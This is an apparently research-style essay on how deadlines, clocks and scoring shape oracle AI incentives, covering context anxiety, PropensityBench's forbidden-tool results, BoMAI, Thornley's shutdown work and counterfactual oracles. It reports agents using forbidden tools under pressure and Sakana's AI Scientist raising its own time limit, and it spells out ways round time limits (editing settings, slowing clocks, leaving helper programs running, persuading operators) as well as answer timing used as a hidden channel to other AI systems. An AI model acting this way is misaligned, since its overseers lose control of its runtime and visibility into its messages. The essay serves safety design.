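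GPT-OSS seemed to rush like an oracle before a deadline, though the incentives in the test don't explain why. The request had no deadline or penalty for lateness, and the model had used almost none of its remaining space. A system that maximised accuracy would have continued. One that valued the user's time very highly might have stopped, but GPT-OSS used some of the time it saved to restate its results.

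The wording of the request suggests a simpler explanation. Wu and colleagues inserted it into the model's own reasoning as a first-person remark that the user wanted an answer soon and that the model would now finish promptly. A language model continues the text it has, and the most likely continuation of that remark is a quick ending. If so, the result is a habit that training could change. Wu and colleagues suggest training on simulated interruptions, rewarding correct answers and penalizing leakage and panic, but they haven't tried it.

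The tests cover single interruptions on two types of problem. The researchers couldn't run the same procedure on closed commercial models, which don't let outsiders edit the working midway. As a rough substitute, they had GPT-5.4-Mini include its working in its visible answer. They found both leakage and panic there, though the model performs well below its usual level when it works this way. The paper's most striking figure, a drop in accuracy of up to 60%, comes from other tests in which the researchers changed the problem midway, so it doesn't measure the effect of time pressure.

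### A limit that the model expects too early

A language model's *context window*, the most text it can take into account at once, works like a deadline, because a model that fills it can't simply carry on. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes adapting the company's programming agent, Devin, to a new model from Anthropic. When the model estimated that it was nearing the end of its window, it began to take shortcuts or leave tasks incomplete, even when it had plenty of room left. Cognition calls this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

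An oracle that underestimates its deadline answers too soon even if its stopping rule is perfect. If the bridge oracle has three hours but estimates that it has one, it answers with 75% accuracy when it could have reached 94%.

Instructions to keep going helped only when Cognition put them at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. The model behaved normally when Cognition switched on a version with a million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens. The actual allowance was no larger than before, so the model seems to have rushed because of its estimate of its limit, not because it had difficulty handling long text. The evidence is informal, because Cognition gives no rates and may have changed other things at the same time, but this is the right comparison for distinguishing the two explanations.

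Anthropic saw the same behaviour when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its engineers tried summarising the earlier text to give the model more room, but that wasn't enough, and they had to clear the window completely and pass written notes to a fresh copy. When they later ran Claude Opus 4.5 with the same software, according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the behaviour was gone and the resets were "dead weight". Opus 4.5 still had a limited window, which again suggests that the haste was a habit acquired in training.

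Cognition's remedy is awkward for oracle designers because it leads the system to expect more time than it will get. If the system later learned to expect an earlier end than the one it had been shown, it would have reason to hurry and to prevent the cut-off, like the bridge oracle with an unknown cut-off. Giving the system an accurate count of the time it has left avoids this problem.

### Deadlines and forbidden shortcuts

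A system short of time can also finish by doing something its instructions forbid. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested how often AI agents do this in simulated workplaces. Each agent has a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one forbidden. The instructions describe the harm the forbidden tool would do. In one scenario, that tool gets access to system logs by forcibly escalating privileges. The safe tool always fails, with a message that the fault lies in the system behind it and not in how the agent used it.

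The agent then receives up to twelve messages of increasing urgency. In the runs that use time pressure, the deadline moves from more than six months away to less than an hour, and the threatened loss from delay grows from under 5% of operations to over 95%. Managers go from checking progress monthly to checking every second. The messages start as automated notices and then come from increasingly senior people, up to executives or board members. Other runs replace time pressure with one of five alternatives, such as loss of money or a threat to replace the agent.

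Across all models and all six pressures, agents used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of runs on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 79%. Without pressure, most models had low rates, such as about 2% for OpenAI's o3, although Qwen3-8B's was 58%. Sehwag and colleagues report that each of the six pressures raised the rate, so time pressure had some effect, but the average doesn't show how much.

The rise from the baseline also overstates the effect of pressure. A full run has thirteen levels, one without pressure and twelve with it, while the baseline covers only the first. An agent with a constant 5% chance of using the forbidden tool at each level, whatever the messages said, would use it in 5% of baseline runs and 49% of full runs. Over a full run, the agent also sees the safe tool fail repeatedly. Sehwag and colleagues find that misuse often begins immediately after the first pressure, which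 a constant chance wouldn't predict, so the messages probably matter. A control group that received the same number of neutral reminders would show how much.

An oracle has no such tools, and its nearest equivalent to the forbidden shortcut is presenting a guess as a finding. The experiment is more useful for its lack of an accepted way to give up. When an agent declared that it was giving up, the simulation sent the next, more urgent message, so only the forbidden tool could complete the task. Under timed answers, by contrast, answering "undetermined" ends the run. An honest way out that the designers accept and don't penalise removes much of the reason for a shortcut, and comparing agents with and without one would directly test that part of the 2012 design.

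### Fixed release times

Under an ordinary deadline, the answer arrives as soon as the oracle commits to it, which can be any time up to the limit. The designers can instead set a *fixed release time*, when they hand over the currently stored answer regardless of when the oracle finished. If the release time is one hour after the start, an oracle that finishes in ten minutes can halt then, and its answer stays stored until the hour is up.

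The oracle can no longer change when its answer is given by finishing early or computing for longer. If it keeps a current best answer, it also has no reason to rush to have one ready in time. The designers now choose when it answers, so they face the stopping problem themselves, and they may know less about the question than the oracle does.

A single release time suits some questions badly. Suppose the engineers value their time at 0.05 an hour, and the oracle's chance of error halves every hour on slow questions, like the bridge question, and every ten minutes on quick ones. The best release times are 2.8 hours for slow questions and 54 minutes for quick ones. If the engineers release everything after 2.8 hours, they lose about 0.08 on each quick question, mostly by waiting for an answer that was ready long before. If they release everything after 54 minutes, they lose about 0.10 on each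 slow question, because the oracle is then right only 73% of the time.

The oracle's operators could sort the questions beforehand and set a separate answer time for each type. If they can't tell the types apart, letting the oracle choose when to answer would avoid the loss from using one time for all of them, but the timing would then give the operators information beyond the answer itself.

### Timing as part of the message

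That extra information matters most for the oracle with a list of permitted answers, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call a *low-bandwidth oracle*. They assume the system would send any message that could let it escape, and make it safe by leaving every such message off the list. Designers who can't inspect each answer can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

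The guarantee fails if the oracle can also choose when to answer and that time is visible. With k permitted answers and m distinguishable times, it can send k × m different messages, which carry up to log₂(k × m) bits. In the earlier example of a yes-or-no answer in any of sixty minutes, that is about 6.9 bits. The figure rises to 12.8 bits if the engineers can see the second at which the answer arrived, and to 22.8 if a log records the millisecond. A safe answer and its timing can combine into a dangerous message, just as two safe half-answers can.

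The danger of the extra bits depends on who receives them. An engineer who gets a "yes" in the 37th minute is unlikely to be manipulated by the number 37. Another AI system that reads the logs could decode a message from that number if both systems had arrived at the same code. Over ten questions the channel carries 69 bits, enough for eight characters of ordinary text. The risk is therefore greater where programs process the answers, or where the times of many runs are recorded together.

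Designers can count each combination of answer and release time as a separate message on the list, subject to the same limit. If they trust messages of up to 5 bits, the list can hold 32 messages. They could let the oracle answer yes or no at any of 15 release times, four minutes apart, which makes 30 messages. Adding "undetermined" at the end of the hour brings the total to 31. With one release time, the list shrinks to three messages, or about 1.6 bits. The engineers must then also be unable to see when the machine stopped working, since a drop in its power use would also reveal the time.

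Closing the timing channel also removes information that honest readers could use. An oracle that stops once it is sure enough will stop early when the evidence is overwhelming, so a quick "yes" deserves more trust than a slow one. Engineers who want that information can ask for it openly by allowing "probably yes" and "probably no" alongside the firm answers. With "undetermined", the oracle has five possible messages at a single release time, or 2.3 bits, and the engineers can read all five before the run begins.

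## Lengthening the run: clocks, time limits and work that outlasts the halt

A deadline or fixed release time works only if the system can't change it. An oracle that grows more accurate the longer it computes scores higher with a later limit, so a limit that cuts its work short also gives it an incentive to get more time.

### What extra time is worth

The bridge oracle under plain accuracy scoring computes until its limit and then answers. If the limit is T hours, k more hours raise its expected score by

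0.5 × 2^(−T) × (1 − 2^(−k))

The last column of the table shows how likely the oracle must be to get caught before trying to take extra time stops raising its expected score. It assumes that the designers give a score of zero to any run in which they catch the oracle taking extra time.

| Limit | Accuracy at the limit | Gain from one more hour | Gain from removing the limit | Break-even chance of being caught, for one more hour |
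|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 65% | 0.177 | 0.354 | 21% |
| 1 hour | 75% | 0.125 | 0.250 | 14% |
| 2 hours | 87.5% | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 6.7% |
| 4 hours | 96.9% | 0.016 | 0.031 | 1.6% |
| 8 hours | 99.8% | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.1% |

The incentive is strongest when the limit is tight. Designers who shorten the limit to give the oracle less opportunity to plan also increase what it would gain by breaking the limit. A generous limit makes the gain small, but a system that maximises its score will still take a small gain if it gives up nothing to get it. Tampering with the timer usually takes time away from working on the bridge, so an extra hour is worth pursuing only if getting it takes less than an hour.

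These figures depend on the oracle's smooth accuracy curve. The oracle working on the proof learns nothing until its fortieth hour, so one more hour at a 39-hour limit is worth 0.5 to it, eight times what an extra hour is worth to the bridge oracle at two hours. Designers who don't know how accuracy grows on a particular question can't tell from the limit alone how much the oracle would gain by extending it.

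An hourly deduction from an oracle's score can remove its incentive to have the time limit extended, but the oracle then gains from a slow clock. At 0.05 an hour, the bridge oracle prefers to stop after 2.8 hours, so extending a four-hour limit would gain it nothing. If the clock ran at half speed, the oracle would in effect lose 0.025 for each real hour. It would compute for 3.8 hours, and its expected score would rise from 0.79 to 0.87.

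### Moving the limit, slowing the clock or working elsewhere

A system can get more time by changing the limit in a settings file, stopping the timer or persuading an operator to allow another hour. It can make the clock show less time than has passed. It can also start work that continues on another machine after the halt.

An oracle that can only write one answer at the end cannot edit a settings file beforehand, but an AI agent that runs programs and edits files while it works may be able to do all three.

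In 2024 Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs machine-learning experiments, had extended the time limit in its own code when its experiments ran too long. Programmers often respond to a timeout by raising the limit, and a language model trained on their code could do the same out of habit, so the edit doesn't show that the system had a goal of running longer. Whatever the reason for the edit, a time limit offers little protection if the system can change the file that contains it.

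### What a clock has to do

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 paper on oracles says that the designers have to define a clock, make the system consult it, and keep the system from altering it, each of which can fail separately.

A definition can leave out some of the work or some of the waiting. Suppose the designers allow the bridge oracle two hours of processor time but count only the main program. If the oracle starts ten copies of itself on other processors, the group can do 22 hours of computing in two hours. Processor time also excludes waiting, so the election oracle could suspend itself until officials had counted the votes, then wake up and report the winner, having used almost none of its allowance. An ordinary clock would count the waiting but allow more computing on faster hardware. The designers therefore need two limits, one on the total computing by every process the run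 starts and one on the time that passes outside.

Even a well-defined clock has no effect while nothing checks it. A program that checks the clock only between stages can start a five-hour stage just before a two-hour limit and finish about five hours late. A trained system may also rely on its own estimate of the time instead of checking the clock. The model in Cognition's programming agent made a similar error when it rushed because it underestimated how much space it had left. An oracle whose estimate runs slow would overrun while appearing to follow its rule.

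A separate hardware timer deals with most of these problems, but anyone with authority to reset it remains a weak point. If operators can see the oracle's unfinished work and grant extensions, the oracle gains by making that work look promising. The designers could forbid extensions once a run has begun, but then a proof that needs 40 hours but is stopped at 39 would have to start again under a longer limit, for a total of 79 hours.

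### Work that continues after the halt

Suppose the bridge oracle leaves a helper program running when it halts. If the oracle's answer is already fixed as "yes", the helper can't improve it. The extra work helps the oracle only if the answer or its score can still change.

A free-text answer might let the oracle get credit for work done after it halts. After two hours, the oracle could write that its verdict will appear in a certain file the next morning, then halt while the helper computes for ten more hours. If the scorer accepts the verdict in the file, the oracle's accuracy rises from 87.5% to about 99.99%. The designers can prevent this by accepting only "yes" or "no", or by scoring only the text in the store when the oracle halts.

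An oracle also has a reason to leave a helper program running after it halts if its score depends on later events. For example, an oracle that has forecast the closure of a bridge could leave a program that writes alarming letters to the council, making the closure more likely. The designers could halt this program along with the oracle, but they may not know it exists. Making the score final before the halt removes this incentive, provided the oracle values only that score.

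The stored work could lead to a second run. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers keeping a system in complete isolation while it runs, shutting it down, and only then looking at its work. He warns that the system may have designed the work to trick readers into reactivating the system outside the isolated environment. Conitzer explains that even a system that cares only about what happens before the shutdown might do this, because it may think there is some chance that people are looking while it is still running.

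An oracle that maximises accuracy benefits from a restart if it returns to the same question with its notes and the designers score the final answer. Two two-hour runs are then equivalent to one four-hour run, and the oracle's accuracy rises from 87.5% to 96.9%. The designers can remove this gain by making the first answer's score final, as long as the oracle doesn't value the scores of later runs. They would still have to treat any request for more time that appears in the stored work with suspicion.

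### Boxed myopic AI

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical system, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), that should have no use for work or power outside its room. Nobody could run it in practice, because the algorithm has to simulate the whole world under a vast number of hypotheses.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and each episode has a fixed number of steps. At each step the system prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. The system chooses its actions to maximise the total reward for the current episode.

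No information can leave the room while the door is shut. The operator can press a button to open the door, but this ends the episode before the door opens. The system immediately receives a reward of 0 and a blank reply for each remaining step, before the operator can leave. A time limit prevents an episode from lasting forever. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode. BoMAI isn't halted permanently, and it learns from earlier episodes, so the end of each episode takes the place of an oracle's halt.

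The room has to be very secure for this to work. In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete layers. He enters text by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum during an episode, the equipment erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues think a large company could afford this, and that the operator's job would be much safer than a coal miner's.

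In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead of the algorithm. The algorithm is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor, and the probability that it does so falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, if its hypotheses include the true description of the world and of the mentor's behaviour.

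The argument for safety depends on the order of events. A plan made during an episode can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then the system has received all its rewards for that episode. Since it chooses its actions only for those rewards, it gains nothing from power outside the room. A helper program that the operator starts at home would also run too late to affect them. The system may still seek power inside the room if that raises its reward.

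#### The stored reward

Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, and someone could alter that memory later. The system might consider whether it could trick the operator into starting an outside process that would eventually change the stored rewards.

How worthwhile this plan looks to the system depends on whether it takes its reward to be the number that the operator enters or the number in the computer's memory. Only the second hypothesis gives it a reason to influence events outside. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses have predicted every past reward equally well, so the system can't use experience to choose between them.

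Cohen and colleagues try to make the system favour the first hypothesis by penalising the use of memory. They represent each hypothesis as a program with ℓ memory cells during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. The program's initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If nothing outside can affect the current rewards, the program can wait until the episode ends to update its model of the outside world. If outside events can affect those rewards, the program has to track them during the episode, which should take more memory.

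Suppose this needs ten extra cells and the two programs are otherwise equal. The penalty divides the second program's weight by 1,024 if β = 0.5, and by ten billion if β = 0.1. As long as the two programs make the same predictions, later evidence won't reverse their ranking.

The formal result assumes that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis in which the current rewards depend on the outside effects of the current episode's actions must use more memory than the true description of the world. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Under these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards the system always plans with a hypothesis under which outside power is useless.

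Their evidence for the memory assumption is preliminary, as they acknowledge. They compared neural networks that had performed well on ten standard learning tasks, using the width of each network's largest layer as a rough measure of its memory. Width generally grew with the number of variables in the task, from 8 units for three variables to 1,600 for 24, but the network for another 24-variable task had only 400. The tasks were also unrelated to each other, whereas the assumption compares modelling a room alone with modelling the same room and the world around it.

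We can't tell from the theorem how many episodes must pass before the system becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for a system that starts with no knowledge, but much less so for a language model, which has learned a great deal about the outside world before anyone puts it in the room.

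### Keeping the operator in the room

The zero-reward rule gives BoMAI a reason to keep the operator inside. Suppose an episode has ten steps and the system expects a reward of 0.8 from each. If the operator leaves after six steps, it collects 4.8 in total, compared with 8 if he stays to the end. Persuading him to stay can gain it up to 3.2 more reward. This incentive is consistent with the claim that the system seeks power only inside the room, because the operator is also in the room.

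Cohen and colleagues consider a related danger, that the system demands high rewards and threatens to harm the outside world if the operator refuses. They argue that this threat would hardly be credible, because the system can act outside only through the operator, who can avoid the harm by doing nothing when he leaves. But this doesn't protect him from an attractive offer. The system could spread a useful proof over all ten steps and keep the essential line for the last, so that an operator who left early would have no usable proof.

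The fixed number of steps limits how much the system can gain this way. After nine steps, keeping the operator is worth only 0.8, and after ten it is worth nothing. The time limit may also give the system an incentive to hurry him. If steps unfinished when time runs out also earn zero, the system gains from quick replies, even if the operator needs longer to judge its work.

The argument about outside power only requires the remaining rewards to be fixed before the door opens, not to be zero. The designers could give the system its average reward so far for each missing step, but this creates the opposite incentive. If the reward for the first step was 1 and the system expects 0.8 from each of the other nine, it gets 10 in total if the operator leaves at once and 8.2 if he stays, so it would do better to make him leave.

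Giving the system the reward it could honestly expect from the remaining steps would make it indifferent to the operator leaving early, but the designers would need a reliable estimate of that reward. It is simpler to open the door at a fixed time and keep the button for emergencies. The operator then doesn't normally decide when to leave, so the system has little to gain by persuading him to stay. The zero-reward rule is still useful in those emergencies because it is easy to learn, and a system that has learned that it will get no more reward after the door opens has no reason to plan for what comes next.

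### Preferences only between runs of the same length

BoMAI's designers fix the length of the episode from outside. A system could instead have preferences that make it unwilling to give anything up for a longer run. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, studies how to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The same problem arises when a timer, rather than a person, halts an oracle.

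Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it to be pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. A patient agent will also accept losses now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the greater the losses it will accept.

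Making the agent indifferent between a short run and a long one doesn't solve the problem, because a slight improvement to the long run would make the agent prefer it. Thornley distinguishes indifference from a *preferential gap*, in which the agent has no preference between two options and may still have none after one of them improves. For example, a person might have no preference between two very different careers, and a small pay rise in one might not change that.

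His proposed solution is an agent that has preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. He counts an agent as preferring one option to another if it always chooses the first, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random.

#### How this removes the reason to tamper

Suppose the bridge oracle keeps its best answer in a register and doesn't know whether its time limit will come after two hours or four. Spending ten minutes tampering with the timer would raise the chance of the longer limit from 10% to 90%.

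| | Leaves the timer alone | Tampers for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the limit is two hours | 0.875 | 0.860 |
| Accuracy if the limit is four hours | 0.969 | 0.965 |
| Expected score over both | 0.884 | 0.954 |

An oracle that maximises its expected score tampers with the timer, because this makes the longer run much more likely. The proposed oracle compares only runs of the same length. Tampering uses up ten minutes whether the limit is two hours or four, so leaving the timer alone is better in both cases and the oracle never tampers.

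This conclusion also assumes that the agent won't give anything up to make one outcome more likely than another if it has no preference between them. A traveller who doesn't mind which of two seats she gets won't pay to choose one. Similarly, if the agent has no preference between runs of different lengths, it won't give anything up to change their probabilities. Thornley calls this property *neutrality*.

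He argues that a competent agent gives every possible run length some probability, whether it tampers with the timer or leaves it alone, because otherwise no later evidence could convince it that it had been wrong. Both options then contain the same possible lengths, so the agent can compare them length by length, as in the table. It therefore need not choose at random between them, as it might if tampering meant a certain long run and leaving the timer alone meant a certain short one.

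The designers also have to define the length of a run carefully. If it were the time until the oracle answered, an oracle with no preference between lengths would have no reason to choose a good time to answer. Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal. In a terminate-on-output design, the designers could count the run as ending when the outside timer goes off, and let the timer continue after the oracle has answered. The oracle could then choose when to answer within each limit but would still have no reason to move the limit.

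#### Training an agent to lack the preference

Developers can train an agent this way by giving it less reward each time it repeats a run length. Suppose the agent chooses between a short run and a long one twice, earning 1 for the first run of a given length and 0.5 for a repeat. Always choosing the long run earns 1.5. Choosing at random earns 1.75 on average, because half the time the lengths differ and the agent earns 2. Alternating would always earn 2, so the developers have to prevent the agent from remembering its earlier choice.

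Thornley and his co-authors found that this kind of training worked well on simple reinforcement-learning agents. This supports the claim that training can make agents choose randomly between run lengths. Concluding that such agents would also leave a timer alone requires the further assumptions about competent agents, which a reasoning model could fail to meet.

### Objections to agents that ignore the length of a run

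An agent that ignores the chance of an early shutdown can be reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it earns another $100 if it keeps running. The chance of an early shutdown is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals, so working earns about $100 on average and stealing earns $3. But the neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether the shutdown comes early ($2 instead of $1) or late ($102 instead of $101). An oracle with the same kind of preferences might take over processors reserved for another job if they made its answers slightly more accurate at every run length, even though its operators would then probably shut it down early.

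He accepts this drawback. Because the agent doesn't resist shutdown, its developers can stop it, train it to dislike stealing and try again. That is a good reply for mistakes that people can detect and repair. It is less reassuring for an oracle that runs once and answers a question about a bridge, since the engineers may not discover the mistake until they have built the bridge.

An agent can also arrange for its long runs to be the ones where it does well, a problem known as *managing the news*. Suppose the oracle's next question is equally likely to be easy or hard. It answers easy questions with 99% accuracy and hard ones with 60%, however long it works. Hard questions always get a four-hour limit, while easy ones get four hours 20% of the time and two hours otherwise. The oracle's average accuracy in four-hour runs is 66.5%. If it could arrange beforehand for 80% of easy questions to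 get the longer limit, that average would rise to about 77%. Accuracy in two-hour runs would stay at 99%, so a neutral oracle would do this if doing so had no downside, even though it would answer no more questions correctly.

Thornley thinks this will rarely cause trouble in practice. The agent has to commit before it learns whether its question is easy, because once it knows that the question is easy, changing the limit takes effort and gains it nothing. Committing in advance also takes resources that the agent could have used for its work. If it finds a way to commit that takes few resources, he expects it to make little effort to hide this, since hiding it would take more, so its overseers could intervene.

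The argument also fails if tampering isn't a disadvantage at every run length. The oracle might reason that if it disables the timer and then gets four hours, it must have more control over the machine than it thought, and could use that control to answer better. Tampering would then look attractive for four-hour runs. He replies that succeeding with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of control, so the oracle would put almost no effort into tampering and would seldom succeed. This reply depends on how the oracle interprets its success, and is harder to verify than the comparison in the table.

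An agent might also block its own shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines an agent that cares only about making paperclips and builds its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. If there were several independent ways to shut the agent down, such an accident would be unlikely to prevent shutdown.

A neutral agent has no reason to sacrifice anything for a longer run, but it may still create other systems to work for it. These helpers are a more serious difficulty for a terminate-on-output design. Thornley argues that exact copies would also be neutral, and that training a new system with different preferences would be difficult and easy for people to notice. But an ordinary program needs no training. If an oracle's score still depends on events after it halts, the oracle can gain by leaving such a program running, however long its own run is. Neutrality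 therefore removes the reason to move the time limit, but the designers still need to make the score final before the halt.

### Systems that want to be halted

Conitzer examines the opposite approach of giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down. The system sits inside a weak barrier, with a strong barrier further out and an off switch between them. If the system has any dangerous ability, it should be able to get through the weak barrier and switch itself off before doing harm. If it can't get through, it pursues its secondary goal of helping the people using it.

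Conitzer worries that such a system might delay its shutdown while it made large changes in the world to ensure that its plan would succeed. It might also create other powerful AI systems first, for example to check that it had really been shut down. Those systems would keep running after it halted, and they might not share its goal of shutting down. It might also postpone the shutdown to finish its secondary task if it had learned in training to complete every task it was given.

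To reduce these risks, he suggests that the system's goal should include shutting down quickly and with little effect on the world, and that the off switch should be simple and reliable. The switch also has to actually shut the system down. If a system's only goal were to press the switch and it kept running afterwards, it might gather resources so that it could keep pressing it.

The goal of being shut down works badly if any answer triggers the halt. A bridge oracle that wanted to be shut down quickly would answer at once, with a 50% chance of being right, because a guess would halt it just as well as a careful answer. Conitzer's alternative is to promise the system a shutdown only if it does a reasonable job on another task. If the designers required 95% confidence, for example, the oracle would have to compute for about 3.3 hours before it could be shut down. But they would then have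 to keep it running after an answer that fell short, so answering would no longer halt it automatically.

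## Getting the answer read and acted on

A terminate-on-output oracle has already shut down when people read its answer, but readers can still raise its score if one of them assigns it or if the score depends on events they can change.

### Scores that readers set

Suppose an engineer gives the bridge oracle 1 if she approves its answer and 0 if she doesn't. In the afternoon she checks the working carefully, and approves 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. By evening she is tired, and approves 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. After an hour of computing, the oracle is right with probability 0.75, so its expected score is

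afternoon: 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.74

evening: 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.86

Another hour of computing would raise the afternoon score only to 0.84. The oracle therefore gains more by holding a finished answer until the evening than by spending an hour improving it for the afternoon. A fixed release time would stop the oracle from choosing when she reads the answer, but the oracle would still gain by making wrong answers look right.

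Developers often train language models on people's ratings. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on the evaluators' preferences. They think it favours outputs that steer the world over ones that simply answer the question.

### Scores that outcomes set

If the outcome sets the score, the oracle can gain from readers who make its forecast come true. In the earlier example, the oracle does best by answering "yes", because the alarmed council then closes the bridge with probability 0.99. Suppose the council would close it with probability only 0.05 if it read nothing. The best unread answer would then be "no", which would be right with probability 0.95. If the council meets only once that month, the oracle gains by answering before the meeting, so this kind of score can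 encourage haste as well as delay.

Asking for probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

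f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast is a *fixed point* if it is still accurate once people have read it, so that f(p) = p. The fixed points here are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table uses the quadratic score from earlier, which is 1 minus twice the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

| Forecast of a run | Probability once people have read it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
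| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The AI gets its highest expected score by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is slightly wrong, and it causes a run that would have been unlikely if the AI had announced 10%.

There is some evidence that real people adjust to predictions in this way. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants chose between taking one box and taking two in five consecutive rounds. After each round, they learned what an AI had predicted. The AI never updated its predictions, but when it always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose significantly because people changed their behaviour. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed relatively stable. The AI did not choose its predictions to steer participants, so the experiment shows only that people's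 reactions can make a prediction based on no special insight more accurate, and that this depends on what is predicted.

### An oracle that nobody can reward for persuasion

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and that release brings the highest possible reward.

Always switching the oracle off before anyone sees its output removes its reason to give that answer, but they argue that this also leaves it no reason to give a useful one. The oracle would also have no incentive to delay or rush, since an answer has the same value whenever it is given.

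### The counterfactual oracle

Their way out is to score the oracle only in rare runs whose answers nobody reads. After the oracle has committed to an answer, a random event decides what happens to it. In most runs the designers shut the oracle down with a reward of 0, and people then read the answer. In a small fraction of runs, there is an *erasure*: no person ever sees the answer, and an automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and scores it. The reward is

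R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. For a question about a number, a *proper scoring rule* is one whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of the number. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general recipe. For any strictly convex function g that has a derivative g′,

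S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o)

With g(o) = o², this becomes 2Fo − o². If the oracle expects F to average m, its expected score is 2mo − o². This equals m² − (m − o)², so it is highest when o = m. If m is 6, the oracle's expected score is 36 if it answers 6 and 32 if it answers 8.

If the probability of erasure is ε, the expected reward for an answer is ε times its expected score in an erased run. The factor ε is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one is best. An answer that people read earns 0, whatever it leads them to do. In an erased run nobody reads the answer, so it can't change F. The oracle therefore does best by reporting what it expects F to be if its answer stays hidden.

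For the council's bridge, that is a 5% chance of closure. Under the quadratic score, a forecast of 5% earns 0.905 on average in an erased run, while a forecast of 99% earns −0.86. If 1% of runs are erased, the expected rewards are about 0.009 and −0.009. The 99% forecast, which did best when the council's reaction counted, now does far worse than the honest forecast of 5%.

The method works only for questions that an automatic system can settle without anyone having read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if someone tests the treatment in the runs where its answer is erased. For the bridge, the engineers would have to load a test span even when they got no advice. The designers can put several questions into one run and add up the scores, so a single erasure can cover a long list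 of forecasts.

If an answer is erased, operators must not ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, which would restore the influence that the erasure was meant to remove. This rule may be hard to keep, because people who have just lost an answer have good reason to ask again. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect operators to rephrase and repeat questions, which would leak information about the hidden answers.

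### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a question whose answer changes when people read it. The oracle had to predict the profit of one of 26 fictional companies. In an erased run, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. In other runs, investors and customers reacted to the forecast, and the profit was

0.7 × unread profit + 0.6 × forecast

The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input identified the company, and it learned only from erased runs.

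Its error fell to zero on erased runs but not on runs that people read. A company that would have made 6 if nobody had read the forecast made 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 when people read a forecast of 6. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true when read, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. In general, if a forecast exactly matches the profit a company would make with nobody reading it, the company makes 30% more than that once people read it. Over all 26 companies, the mean squared error was about 19, and the best company beat its forecast by 7.5.

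The experiment shows that the reward teaches a learner to describe a world where nobody reads its answer, and how much accuracy this can lose when people do read it. It doesn't show that erasure would restrain a manipulative system, because the network couldn't plan or choose its answers for their effects. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because of this loss of accuracy. Once the user has read the answer, the premise that nobody reads it is false, so the answer describes the wrong world if the outcome depends on what the user believes.

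The loss matters little for the bridge oracle's usual question, because reading "yes" doesn't change how much weight a given design can carry. It matters most for questions about markets, elections and public decisions, where an oracle scored on what actually happens also has the most to gain from steering people.

### When the counterfactual oracle answers

Erasure doesn't remove the incentive to delay. If 1% of runs are erased, the bridge oracle's expected reward under the plain accuracy score is 0.01 × a(t), which is 0.0075 after one hour and 0.00875 after two. These are a hundred times smaller than before, but they still rise every hour. The election oracle still gains by waiting for the count, so it needs a deadline.

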